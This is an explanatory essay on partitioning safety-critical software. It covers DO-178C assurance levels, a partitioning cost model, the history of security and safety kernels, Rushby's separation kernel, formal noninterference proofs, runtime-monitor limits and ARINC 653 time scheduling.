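# Partitioning safety-critical systems so that only a small core needs the highest assurance

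## Why one critical function raises the assurance cost of everything beside it

Partitioning is a way of building a computer system so that a fault in one program cannot disturb the others. Engineers use it where a software failure can kill people, above all in aircraft, largely to save money. An aircraft maker has to give the authorities evidence that its software is fit to fly, and that evidence costs most for the few programs whose failure could bring the aircraft down. If those programs share a computer with ordinary ones and nothing separates them, the maker must produce the expensive evidence for all of them. Partitioning is meant to limit this requirement to a small part of the system.

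The strategy predates its use in aircraft and goes back to the security kernels of the 1970s, small operating-system cores that kept users' data apart on shared machines. It now extends to monitors that check software trained on data. Civil aviation is a good place to start because its rules specify what a developer must show at each assurance level.

### Assurance levels and their objectives

The worst consequence of a component's failure determines its assurance level, which is how rigorous the evidence for that component must be. Civil avionics software has five levels, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure would not affect safety. DO-178C, guidance that the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011, specifies the evidence required at each level. Under *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance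 from the EU aviation regulator EASA, DO-178C is an acceptable means of compliance, and developers who use it should satisfy every objective for their software's level.

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, points out that a separate safety assessment determines the software's level. The assessors classify the effect a given malfunction would have on the aircraft and the people in it as a "failure condition", and give the software a matching level. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes the scale. A catastrophic condition may cause multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft, and flight control computers typically belong in this category. A hazardous condition may seriously or fatally injure a few people and give the crew more work than they can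 sustain. A major condition noticeably reduces the crew's ability to manage the aircraft. A minor condition requires only crew actions "well within their capabilities", in the words of a proposed rule from the FAA, the US regulator. Passenger entertainment, the example in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), is Level E.

DO-178C lists objectives for each level. These are things the developer has to show, such as that the requirements are consistent or that the tests exercise every statement in the code. The table gives Umer's counts of the objectives for Levels A to D and the test coverage each level requires. Level E has no objectives, but the developer still has to justify the classification to the authority.

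| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage measure |
| E | No effect | 0 | Nothing |

The big increase in assurance work comes between Level D and Level C. Holloway and Graydon rewrote DO-178C as an explicit argument, which shows why. At Level D, the argument has two main links: the high-level requirements properly refine what the system needs from the software, and the finished program satisfies those requirements. The developer has to show little about how the programmers got from the requirements to the program. At Level C, the developer must also provide evidence about the low-level requirements, software architecture and source code in between. *A Lean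 and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) likewise states that the objectives for verifying code do not apply at Level D or below.

Above Level C, the number of objectives rises only slightly, which understates the added work. Level B adds seven objectives, but it also requires independence for twelve that Level C already imposes, so somebody other than the author has to do the checking. Level A adds only two more, but one of them is a much harder standard of testing. For example, a line of code might deploy reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Level C needs only one test, with both conditions true, so that the statement runs. Level B needs a second test in which the thrust does not deploy. Level A needs a third, because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.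 Real decisions can have many more conditions and so need more tests, and somebody has to construct, run, trace and review each one.

So the number of objectives is a sign that the work grows, but a poor measure of how much. The mix of objectives is a little more informative. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) counts 9 verification objectives among Level D's 26 objectives and 43 among Level A's 71. Verification objectives therefore increase almost fivefold from Level D to Level A, while all the others together increase from 17 to 28.

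### How criticality spreads

Suppose an autopilot shares its processor with a program that displays maintenance messages. A wrong message would be a nuisance, so on its own computer the message program might be Level D or E. On the shared processor, however, a bug could make it overwrite the memory where the autopilot keeps its target altitude, or get stuck in a loop and never release the processor. A bug in the message program could then be as harmful as the worst autopilot failure, and since the worst consequence sets the level, the message program is now Level A software.

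Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), a report for the FAA and NASA, states the general rule that less critical software takes on the criticality of the most critical software it can affect, unless something stops faults from propagating. The developer must either develop all the software to the highest level or show that faults cannot spread. Rushby also noticed that if every line in an autopilot's computer has to meet Level A, designers have a reason to leave out anything not strictly essential, including features that would make the aircraft safer, such as continuous self-testing or messages that merely inform the pilot.

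Certification could miss the bug because it requires assurance in proportion to the consequences of failure. Reviewers examined the message program as Level D software, so nobody searched it for faults that could affect an autopilot. Designers also need to consider more than whether losing both functions would be catastrophic if their shared processor died, because, as Rushby argues, malfunction is often worse than loss. When a processor dies, the crew or a backup can take over, but an autopilot that receives a corrupted altitude keeps running as if the altitude were correct.

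Rushby advised against letting programs share a machine without partitions even when all of them are Level A, as some engineers had suggested. Certification requires assurance that a program performs its intended function and that it has no unintended effects, and the second is generally much harder to provide. A tester can check the intended function by going down the list of requirements, supplying inputs and comparing outputs. Ruling out unintended effects means establishing something about everything the program might ever do to anything else on the machine, which no list of requirements covers. A program's own tests may not reveal such an effect, because a temporary overflow can damage another program's data and leave the program that caused it working perfectly. Functions moved onto a shared computer can also affect one another in ways that nobody considered when each was approved separately.

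Partitioning still requires this harder kind of assurance, but engineers provide it once, for the isolating mechanism, rather than for each program. They argue that the mechanism stops any program from harming its neighbours, whatever mistakes that program contains.

### Partitions, the certified core and the trusted computing base

Traditionally, designers separated functions physically, giving each its own computer in what is called a federated architecture. Faults tend to stay where they occur because the functions share so little, but the system needs many computers, each with its own weight and its own need for power, cooling and maintenance. When functions share a machine, designers have to restore the separation deliberately, which they do with partitions. A partition holds a program with its own memory and its own share of processor time, which programs in other partitions cannot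 take. Rushby's "Gold Standard" for partitioning is fault containment as good as separate computers would give.

On a single processor, a small piece of operating-system software called the kernel usually controls the memory management unit, the circuit that checks or translates the memory addresses a program uses. The kernel sets the tables that define which memory each partition may access, and the processor's protected mode stops ordinary programs from changing those tables.

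This partitioning mechanism needs at least as much assurance as the most critical function it protects, because if it fails, the maintenance program can reach the autopilot again. *Software partitioning for safety-critical airborne systems in practice* (Keuning, 2000) describes a Dutch helicopter project that followed this reasoning. Its display-management unit held software of Levels A, B and E, and the design called for partitioning software at Level A. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction shows that evidence of partitioning integrity is an objective even for less critical software, at Level D.

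The certified core is the part of a system that must meet the highest assurance level, including whatever mechanism isolates it from the rest. In the example, it consists of the autopilot and the kernel, but not the maintenance program. The trusted computing base, a related term from computer security, is everything that must work correctly for a stated safety or security property to hold, so it varies with the property. For the property "the maintenance program cannot alter the autopilot's memory", it includes the kernel, the processor and the memory management unit, but not the autopilot. For the property "the aircraft holds its altitude", it also includes the autopilot and the sensors that measure altitude, so a proof of the first property does not prove the second.

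### When partitioning pays

A simple model shows what decides whether the effort is worthwhile. Let a system have N lines of code, of which a share p is critical. Let a line cost *a* to develop and assure at the top level and *b* at a low level. The isolating kernel has K lines, all of them at the top level. Then:

- cost without partitioning = aN
- cost with partitioning = apN + b(1 − p)N + aK
- saving = (a − b)(1 − p)N − aK

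Partitioning saves the reduction in assurance cost for every line of code that no longer needs top-level evidence, minus the cost of the kernel. This calculation excludes the cost of integrating the parts.

With N = 100,000 lines, a = 2, b = 1 and K = 10,000, the system costs 200,000 units without partitioning. If 10% of it is critical, the partitioned version costs 130,000 units: 20,000 for the critical code, 90,000 for the rest and 20,000 for the kernel. The certified core is 20,000 lines, half of them kernel. If 80% is critical, the lower rate applies to only 20,000 lines. This saves 20,000 units, which is the cost of the kernel, so the total is the same as without partitioning. Above 80%, partitioning costs more than it saves.

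These multipliers illustrate how the formula behaves and are not measured values. A real top-level line may cost much more or less than twice a low-level one, and the break-even point shifts considerably with that ratio. If top-level lines cost only 10% more than the others, a 10,000-line kernel never saves enough to cover its own cost in a system of this size, however little of the system is critical. Separating two levels saves less when their costs are closer, so the case for separating Level B software from Level A is weaker than the case for separating Level E.

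Kernel size matters just as much. Rushby distinguishes designs that run the partitions on top of a full operating system from designs that run them directly on a minimal kernel, with each partition having its own operating-system services. In the first kind, separation relies on a great deal of operating-system code, all of which counts toward K. If K is 50,000 lines and the other values are unchanged, there is no saving at any p.

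Keuning's helicopter was close to the end of the model where partitioning helps least. The components below Level A were relatively small, and the team seriously considered building everything to Level A. Keuning wrote that the initial effort alone might have favoured doing so. The team chose partitioning because an avionics unit acquires new maintenance and debugging features over the years, and without partitions each addition would have to meet Level A. The model can include these changes. In the 80% case, where partitioning only breaks even at first, if the engineers eventually rewrite all 20,000 non-critical lines, the rewrite takes 20,000 units with partitions and 40,000 without, so partitioning saves 20,000 units overall. In the actual project, developing the partitioning took about 1% of the total effort.

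Reuse also lowers the cost, since m projects sharing one kernel each bear only aK/m. If four projects share the kernel in the example, it costs each of them 5,000 units, the total at 10% critical code falls from 130,000 to 115,000, and the break-even share rises from 80% to 95%. These figures are a best case because they assume that a team can produce the evidence once and reuse it on every project. Holloway and Graydon note that the FAA has long approved software only as part of specific products, so the kernel goes before the authorities again with each new aircraft.

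The model also uses the same cost for every top-level line, although the effort of mathematically proving a kernel correct may grow faster than the kernel's size. It also leaves out the execution time that separation adds. In Keuning's early measurements, one method of memory protection added up to 50% to execution time, enough to rule partitioning out. Another added well below 5%, and the team used that one.

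The low cost *b* is justified only under a more serious assumption, that code outside the core cannot contribute to a catastrophe. Blocking stray writes and runaway loops does not guarantee this. Rushby pointed out that programs in separate partitions are seldom independent, because some supply data or commands to others. A lower-level program may send a wrong airspeed to a Level A display through an intended channel, and the display may show it to the pilot even though every partition is intact. DO-178C does not settle the matter, because it takes the software's level and requirements from the separate safety assessment. Holloway and Graydon doubted that the two processes could stay separate as software and aircraft systems become more entangled. A history of partitioning therefore has to cover both how small engineers can make the certified core and whether hazards stay within the partitions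 assigned to them.

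## Small verifiable kernels for security and safety, 1972 to 1995

Military computer security produced the early designs for a small certified core. The US Air Force's airlift command mostly flew unclassified cargo but sometimes used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions. By 1970 it wanted to keep classified and unclassified records on one mainframe and let people without security clearance use it. If nothing separated the users, everyone would need clearance for the most secret file on the mainframe, much as every program that shares a computer with an autopilot must meet Level A if nothing separates them.

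The shared machines of the 1960s offered little separation between users. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls being a trainee at the System Development Corporation, a research contractor funded mostly by the military. He and some colleagues wrote a program that took over the operating system and moved other users' programs to make room for their own. The staff responded with programs that monitored the users, and the users found ways to abort or replace the monitors. The users only wanted to get their work done sooner, and as far as Schaefer knows, nobody spied on anyone's data.

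### The reference monitor and the security kernel

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of an expert panel that the Air Force had convened to plan its security research. The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that stands between programs and the information they want. A member of that panel, Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives three requirements for it:

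- It checks every access to information against a security policy.
- It protects itself from tampering.
- It is small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The policy does not protect a file if a program can reach it by a route that avoids the check, or if a program can alter the monitor, as Schaefer's friends did. The monitor must be small because nobody can establish the other two properties for a mechanism too large to understand. The computer scientist Ben Di Vito later adapted the three requirements to avionics.

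Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, proposed implementing the reference monitor as a security kernel, a small operating-system core that contains all the security checks. A program has to call the kernel to read a file, because the processor's protected mode stops the program from reaching the disk directly. The kernel compares the clearance of the program's user with the classification of the file, and denies the request if the policy forbids the access. If the policy permits it, the kernel adds the data to the program's memory tables, which the hardware enforces from then on.

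Most of these kernels enforced a policy that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalised at the research organisation MITRE in about 1973. One rule stops a program from reading data classified above its own level. Another, called the *-property, stops it from writing to anything classified below its level. The second rule applies even to a program run by a general, who is presumably allowed to write an unclassified letter, because the program might contain a bug or hidden hostile code that copies a secret into a public file. The *-property prevents this whatever the code does, so nobody has to inspect the program. Partitioning in avionics depends on the same kind of guarantee.

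### What the kernel builders found

The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) shows how hard even a small kernel was to verify. Ford Aerospace began work on it in 1978, planning to put a security kernel beneath a layer that would look like Unix to users. Perrine (2002) writes in *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)* that the developers considered the Unix kernel of the time, with 10,000 lines of code and 48 system calls, much too big to specify or verify formally. The KSOS kernel had 32 calls. The developers modelled it as a machine that starts in a secure state, and set out to prove that every call keeps it in a secure state.

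They still had to split the specification into five pieces and verify them separately. The theorem prover needed extensive human help and proved only "enough of the theorems" to give significant assurance. The proofs also concerned the specification, so the code could still be wrong. Rushby noted in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) that the KSOS team gave only illustrative proofs about the code. No whole kernel's code was proved correct until the seL4 microkernel in 2009.

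A more basic problem was that the policy made some ordinary jobs impossible. Rushby's example is the program that queues files for a shared printer. It must read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. If the queued files were also at the highest level, users with lower clearance could not check on their own print jobs, so the files keep their owners' classifications. But the program must delete each file after printing it, and deleting a lower-level file counts as writing to a lower level, which the *-property forbids. The designers therefore had to exempt the program from that rule.

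They called such an exempt program a trusted process. KSOS had trusted processes for printing, for backing up and restoring data, and for parts of its network connection. Each one was part of the trusted computing base, because an error in it could leak secrets even if the kernel worked perfectly. In the cost model for partitioning, the kernel's size K stayed fairly small while the critical share p grew. The verifiers also didn't know what to prove about a trusted process, because the policy's mathematical model had no test for when a program should be exempt.

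The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages could move up freely, but a human officer had to approve each message going down. The Guard ran on KSOS, whose kernel permitted only upward flow. Trusted processes therefore had to bypass the kernel's main rule to carry every downward message, which was the sensitive part of the Guard's job. Rushby quotes another researcher's report that verifying those processes took far more resources than planned, and he doubts that the kernel contributed much to the Guard's security. Perrine judges KSOS more favorably and points out that several Navy and Air Force systems ran on it. But the two he names, the ACCAT Guard and the USAFE Guard, were gateways between levels, the kind of application that fits the kernel's policy worst.

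The kernels were also slow to become products, and many never did. An effort to rebuild Multics, a security-conscious time-sharing system, around a kernel lost its funding in 1976, early in the design. *KVM/370 in Retrospect* (Gold, Linde and Cudney, 1984) describes a kernel-based version of an IBM operating system that began as a small research project in 1976 and had been in continuous development since 1978. The port of KSOS to the VAX, a newer computer from Digital Equipment, ended in September 1988, shortly after the first user logged in. Digital's own VAX security kernel got further, but the company cancelled the kernel's evaluation in 1990 because it judged the market too small.

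That evaluation would have used the Orange Book, the US government's 1983 criteria for grading secure systems. By 1990, according to Lipner, only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at any of the top three grades, and only one of them, Honeywell's SCOMP, had a security kernel. He attributes the shortage largely to weak demand. Commercial customers did not want the military's rules on classified information, and in a Navy experiment with secure email, a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable. Trusted processes made such systems practical but undermined the mathematical argument for trusting the systems.

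This record is evidence against writing one policy for the whole system into the kernel, because every function that does not fit the policy becomes an exception that someone has to verify. It is much weaker evidence against using small kernels to isolate programs, because customers who do not need military classifications will not pay for them, however good the isolation is.

### Rushby's separation kernel

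Rushby proposed taking the policy out of the kernel. He asked designers to imagine first that each component had its own computer, with cables only between components that needed to communicate. Most of the security then comes from the absence of other cables. If users of different clearances have separate machines and can share information only through a file server, only the file server has to enforce the policy. It runs a single program, which engineers can verify against its own requirements. A printer server can also have its own machine and delete old print files through a specific service that the file server provides. That service is easier to examine than a general exemption from the *-property.

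His main example was a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network:

1. A "red" component receives readable data from the computer.
2. An encryption unit encrypts the data and passes it to a "black" component, which sends it over the network.
3. The red and black components also have to exchange packet headers in readable form, so a second connection bypasses the encryption unit.
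4. A "censor" on this bypass checks that everything crossing it looks like a legitimate header.

User data must never reach the network unencrypted. The red component's software is too large to verify, but only the censor's software has to be correct to meet this requirement. A faulty or hostile red component could still disguise a little data as headers. Rushby claimed that a fairly simple censor could reduce this leak to an acceptable rate.

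Four separate computers would be wasteful for a small device, so Rushby imitated them on a single processor with what he called a separation kernel. The kernel gives each component a simulated machine, which he called a regime, and provides only the connections in the original design. No component should be able to detect that it is sharing hardware. The kernel contains no rules about classified information. The censor needs no special privileges, because its power comes from its position between the red and black regimes.

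A British defence laboratory had already built such a kernel, the Secure User Environment (SUE), for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory, or roughly 10 kilobytes, including its data. To keep it small, its designers gave each regime a fixed area of memory and its own devices, so the kernel did not have to allocate memory or operate the devices. They also banned direct memory access, in which a device writes to memory without going through the processor, because it bypasses the memory protection. The ban could have slowed input and output, so they needed special-purpose hardware to compensate. Apart from providing the communication channels, the kernel did little more than pass interrupts (signals from devices) to the right regime and switch between regimes.

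### Proving separation

The usual method of verification, which checked which variables an operation touched, could not verify even that switch. When the red regime gives up the processor, the kernel saves red's registers (the processor's small working stores) and loads black's. Under this method, an operation on red's behalf could touch only red's values, so the switch failed the check even though it leaks nothing.

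Rushby's alternative, proof of separability, compares the real machine with the private machine each regime is supposed to have. Let X be the complete state of the real machine, and let RED(X) and BLACK(X) be the states of the two private machines that X represents. When the real machine performs an operation *op* for red, two conditions must hold:

- RED(*op*(X)) = *op′*(RED(X)), where *op′* is the corresponding operation on red's private machine
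- BLACK(*op*(X)) = BLACK(X)

The first condition requires that red get exactly the result it would have got alone, and the second requires that nothing change for black. The switch satisfies the second condition because it only moves black's register values from a storage area into the processor, and BLACK locates the same values in either place.

Four more conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. Red's devices may affect red only in ways that depend on the devices' activity and red's state. Other regimes' devices may not affect red. The outputs of red's devices, and the next operation the machine performs for red, may depend only on red's state. The same conditions apply to every other regime.

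These conditions describe complete isolation, but a useful system has some permitted channels. Rushby's solution was to cut those channels for the proof. Suppose the red regime sends messages to the black regime by writing to a shared memory area, M. The verifier replaces M with two unconnected areas, M1 for red to write and M2 for black to read. If the regimes in this altered system are completely isolated, M was the only channel between them. Rushby admitted that proving something about one system by examining another might look specious, but he considered it sound because the two systems differ only in the names of some memory areas, so the verifier can fully understand the consequences of the change.

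The proof does not cover time partitioning. None of the six conditions limits how long a regime waits for the processor, and in the SUE, which had only space partitioning, each regime ran until it yielded the processor. Rushby considered this a reliability problem rather than a security problem, since the whole machine served a single function. On an aircraft, however, a maintenance program stuck in a loop would stop an autopilot on the same processor.

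### From security to safety

A kernel that stops a program from leaking a secret might also stop it from doing something dangerous. In the 1980s the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleagues used the term "safety kernel" for a central place to hold a system's safety mechanisms. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked which safety requirements such a design could guarantee. He concluded that it could rigorously rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. This conclusion does not extend to faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something it should.

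The reason lies in what the verifiers do not know. They want a guarantee that holds whatever the software above the kernel does, so they cannot assume anything about which operations it will request. Let C be the set of operations the kernel offers and C* the set of all finite sequences of them. A property P is guaranteed only if:

P(s) is true for every sequence s in C*

C* includes the empty sequence, in which the software requests nothing. A kernel can guarantee that the software never does x, because this is already true of the empty sequence and the kernel can make it true of all the others by refusing x. But no kernel can guarantee that the software does y without doing y itself, since the software does not do y in the empty sequence.

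Kevin Wika and John Knight at the University of Virginia tried to turn this idea into a practical design. In *On the enforcement of software safety policies* (1995), they analysed which policies a safety kernel should enforce. They expected large programs to contain errors even after extensive checking, and in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* they proposed verifying the properties of a small kernel instead of a large amount of application software. In his dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, Wika also studied whether developers could reuse the kernel's implementation.

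One of their test cases was the Magnetic Stereotaxis System, an experimental device for brain surgery. As Knight, Cass and colleagues, in *Testing a Safety-Critical Application*, explain, it moves a small magnet, called a seed, through the brain by varying a magnetic field from outside. Two invented rules for such a device show the difference between what a kernel can and cannot enforce:

- **Enforceable:** the software never commands a field stronger than a fixed limit. All commands pass through the kernel, which compares each with the limit and blocks any that exceed it.
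- **Unenforceable:** the software eventually brings the seed to its target. The kernel can block bad commands, but if the software never sends good ones, the seed does not arrive.

Some prohibitions are hard for a small kernel to enforce. To enforce "Never push the seed into an artery", for example, the kernel would need the locations of the seed and the arteries. The imaging system and the software that interprets its pictures would then become part of the trusted computing base, and the kernel might no longer be small enough to verify.

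### Schneider's limit on monitors

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, proved this limit in general in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered any monitor that watches a program run and stops it when its next step would break a rule. The monitor observes only the steps taken so far, and cannot analyse the program's code to predict what it will do. The rule must therefore be one that a single run can satisfy or break by itself, and every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Nothing the run does later can repair a violation, since the monitor has already stopped it.

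Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties, usually summarised as "nothing bad happens". The field limit is one. Bringing the seed to its target is a liveness property, "something good eventually happens", and a monitor can never detect a violation of it because the seed might still arrive later. Schneider's result shows that monitors can enforce only safety properties, but it does not guarantee that they can enforce every one. Suppose the device must switch off the field within one second of the seed leaving its planned path. A monitor can detect exactly when the device breaks this rule, but stopping the program does not switch off the field. The kernel would have to switch it off, so the clock, the position sensor and the shutdown code would all need the assurance that the rule demands.

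Schneider's proof also explains why Rushby had to establish separation by analysing the kernel in advance. Whether black has learned one of red's secrets depends on what black would have observed if the secret had been different. A monitor that observes only one run cannot check this, because it requires comparing runs. The problem is especially awkward for covert channels, in which a program signals through side effects such as delays. Butler Lampson had discussed these channels in 1973 as part of what he called the confinement problem.

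The safety a kernel can provide by forbidding actions therefore depends on whether the system can safely stop. Knight observed in *Software Development for Safety-Critical Medical Applications* that many medical devices may lose some or all of their function as long as they do no harm. For such a device, a kernel that blocks dangerous commands could provide much of the protection the patient needs. But an aircraft in flight needs its flight controls to keep working, which a kernel cannot ensure even by blocking every wrong command. The flight control software still has to meet Level A, and the kernel has to give it enough processor time to run.

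## Separating programs in memory and time: ARINC 653 and its requirements, 1992 to 2003

The Secure User Environment kept programs out of each other's memory, but each program held the processor until it yielded. Aircraft need to divide processor time as reliably as memory. In 1992, DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, also gave avionics developers a formal incentive to provide both kinds of separation. It accepted partitioning as a way to isolate software components, contain their faults and potentially reduce the work of verifying them.

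In 1999, Rushby described what this protection has to include. Space partitioning prevents one partition from changing another's code or private data, or commanding its devices. Protecting devices can matter as much as protecting memory. Rushby writes that a software fault on the Clementine spacecraft sent garbage over an unguarded data bus, and a device on the bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. Time partitioning prevents one partition from affecting the service another gets from shared resources. A partition has to get the processor at the right times, and the processor has to run at its expected speed while the partition is using it.

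### The Gold Standard and its alternative

Under Rushby's Gold Standard, a partitioned computer should stop faults from spreading as effectively as an imaginary system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all communication between partitions. Designers and certifiers can use this as a benchmark, because any path for faults that exists only on the shared computer is a weakness in the design. The standard is less useful to someone writing a program for one of the partitions, because the imaginary system isn't available for testing.

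Engineers at the avionics maker Collins suggested instead requiring that software in one partition not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. A developer can then test a program on the real computer with the other partitions empty and expect it to run the same way once they are full.

The alternative standard is hard to apply because few programs work alone. An autopilot may get its airspeed from another partition, so developers testing it have to put a stand-in program there to supply the value. The autopilot's behaviour is supposed to depend on that value, but the standard, read literally, forbids any such effect. It needs an exception for intended communication, and someone then has to define which effects are intended. The original standard avoids this problem because its imaginary system already includes the dedicated lines.

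*Partitioning and Protection*, Rushby's slides for a discussion session, takes definitions of two strengths of protection from CAST-2, a paper by certification authorities. Component A is strictly protected from component B if nothing B does affects A's operation, and safely protected if nothing B does affects A's safety properties. A display that sometimes redraws a millisecond late because of another component is not strictly protected from it, but may be safely protected if the delay is harmless.

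### Di Vito's formal model

For space partitioning, *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1998) makes the comparison with separate computers exact enough to prove. It adapts noninterference, an idea from computer security. If one user must not learn about another's activity, noninterference requires that deleting all of the second user's commands not change what the first user sees.

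Let C be the list of commands that the shared computer executes, with the commands of different applications interleaved. Let D(C) be the list of results those commands produce. Let P be an operation that keeps only the entries in a list that belong to one application, *a*. Di Vito's requirement is that, for every application:

P(D(C), *a*) = D(P(C, *a*))

The left side is *a*'s results when everything runs together. The right side is *a*'s results when its commands run alone, as if on a separate computer. If partitioning works, the two sides are equal.

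In Di Vito's example, one program reads 7 from a sensor, adds 1 and sends the sum to an actuator. A second program does the same with a reading of 12 from another sensor and sends its sum to another actuator. Suppose the system mistakenly gives both programs the same memory location for their sums. If each finishes before the other starts, the actuators correctly receive 8 and 13. But if the second program runs after the first stores its sum and before the first sends it, the 13 overwrites the 8 and both actuators receive 13. The first program's results are then 7, 8, 13 instead of the 7, 8, 8 it would produce alone, so the equation fails.

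Only one of these orders exposes the error, and a test could easily miss it. Di Vito therefore proved the equation for every list of commands that obeys the kernel's access rules. He did so for three simplified designs, using PVS, a system for writing specifications and checking proofs about them:

- **Fixed memory.** Each application has its own memory permanently, and applications cannot communicate. The proof needed about ten supporting lemmas.
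- **Shared registers.** Applications also take turns using the processor's registers, and the kernel saves and restores the contents. This proof needed about 30 lemmas, because the rules must also ensure that each application's instructions run only between a restore and the matching save.
- **Messages.** Applications communicate through kernel services, and the proof shows that a message cannot disturb the memory of a third application.

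The third proof required a different comparison because an application that receives messages cannot produce the right results with every other application's commands deleted. Di Vito therefore gave each application separate memory but kept one common record of messages inside the kernel. This did not rule out the kernel mixing up messages in transit, so a fourth proof compares the kernel with an imaginary set of kernels, one for each message channel. The fourth proof shows that the channels do not interfere with each other, but not that each one delivers its messages correctly.

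Ordinary noninterference was too strict for this purpose. Rushby explained that security rules control whether information may flow from A to B, but not what the flow does to B. Once a rule allows A to send B a message, the rule cannot be used to distinguish that message from damage to B's private data.

None of the proofs covers time. *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1999) describes two rival models that included scheduling, one by Bruno Dutertre and Victoria Stavridou and the other by Matthew Wilding, David Hardin and David Greve. Neither allowed partitions to communicate, so none of these models covered both scheduling and communication between partitions. Di Vito's designs were also abstractions, and engineers would still have to show that a real processor and kernel behave like them.

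### Keeping memory separate

On a real processor, the kernel and the memory management unit enforce the access rules. At each switch, the kernel saves the outgoing program's registers and reloads the incoming program's, including those that determine which memory a program can reach. The incoming program then continues where it stopped.

If every program finishes its work before its turn ends, the kernel can instead restart each one from a fixed point without saving its registers. It can then leave the previous program's values in some registers, provided the developers have verified that the new program does not rely on them. A security kernel could not allow this, because the leftover values might be secret. Rushby considered it acceptable in avionics, where the aim is to protect a correct program from a faulty one, and a correct program does not use the leftover values.

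Both methods depend on engineers knowing exactly how the processor behaves, down to its minor registers, but commercial processors have design errors and incomplete documentation. Rushby cites a study that counted 102 reported bugs in versions of Intel's 80x86 processors up to 1995. He also mentions reports that an ordinary program could halt or hang some processors without the kernel being able to intervene.

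Commercial memory management units are also more complicated than aircraft need. They can move memory around flexibly, but a partitioned system can use a fixed layout. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations* (Krodel, 2004), a report for the FAA, also concludes that such systems need fixed sizes and locations for working memory. The extra circuitry adds a hazard, because radiation can flip a bit in the address translation tables and send one partition's memory accesses to another partition's memory. Rushby preferred hardware that only checks addresses, because two faults would then have to coincide for this to happen.

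The designers of the Secure User Environment banned direct memory access because it bypasses memory protection. Rushby suggested less drastic measures, such as hard-wiring some of a device's address lines so that the device can reach only the memory of the partition that controls it.

### Software fault isolation

Software fault isolation can also keep programs apart, and it doesn't need a memory management unit. A tool examines a program's machine code and checks where it reads, writes and jumps. The tool can check addresses known in advance just once. For addresses that the program calculates as it runs, it inserts instructions that check each one just before use. Rushby reports that an optimised version adds only 4% to execution time.

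The main drawback is that engineers have to analyse every program, whereas they can certify a hardware-based mechanism once. A tool could automate the analysis, but engineers would then have to certify the tool instead. Rushby thought the method might suit a computer with one critical function and a few optional extras, because the tool could confine the extras and leave the critical program unchanged.

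A further objection is that radiation could corrupt an address after the tool has approved it. Rushby calculated how much this adds to the risk. Suppose a radiation hit affects a given program with probability *p*, and a program that is hit damages one of its neighbours with probability *q*. If a program moves from its own processor to one that it shares with *n* similar programs, its risk rises from *p* to:

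*p* + *n* × *p* × (*q*/*n*) = *p*(1 + *q*)

More neighbours mean more hits, but each is less likely to damage this program, so *n* cancels out. Even if every hit spread to a neighbour, the risk would only double, and Rushby thought the actual increase was unlikely to be significant.

### How much of the operating system to trust

Running partitions on a minimal kernel, with operating-system services inside each partition, leaves far less code to certify than running them on a full operating system. The services can also differ between partitions, so a critical function might have only a few while a less critical one might run something close to a commercial operating system. An error in a partition's services stays inside that partition.

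Some services are hard to divide this way. If several partitions store files on one disk, a single program has to manage the disk and keep their files apart. Designers can put this program in its own partition, but Rushby points out that it is logically an extension of the kernel. It can break the separation between the partitions that use it, so the certified core is larger than the kernel alone.

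The same is true of the board support package, the software that adapts an operating system to a particular computer. Krodel notes that developers typically customise it heavily for each application and computer, and that much of it runs with the same privileges as the kernel. Reusing a kernel therefore saves less, because each project may still need its own board support package.

### ARINC 653 and a worked schedule

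ARINC 653, an industry standard for programs running in partitions, was first issued in January 1997. It defines the calls that applications use to get services from the operating system. Its main purpose is to make programs portable, so that one using only these calls should need few changes to run on another supplier's operating system.

The standard assumes two levels of scheduling. The operating system gives each partition fixed windows of time in a cycle called the major frame, which repeats indefinitely. Within its windows, each partition decides which of its own tasks to run, according to their priorities. Here is an invented schedule with a 40 ms major frame:

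| Time in the frame | Partition running |
|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | Flight control |
| 5–15 ms | Displays |
| 15–20 ms | None |
| 20–25 ms | Flight control |
| 25–33 ms | Maintenance |
| 33–40 ms | None |

Suppose the maintenance program gets stuck in a loop:

1. At 25 ms the kernel sets a timer for 33 ms and starts the maintenance program.
2. The program enters the loop and never gives up the processor.
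3. At 33 ms the timer interrupts the processor, which returns control to the kernel. The maintenance program cannot prevent this, because only the kernel can change the timer.
4. The kernel saves the maintenance program's state, and at 40 ms it starts flight control on time.

In the next frame, the maintenance program resumes its loop and wastes another 8 ms. It does no useful work, but flight control still gets 5 ms every 20 ms and the displays still get 10 ms every 40 ms.

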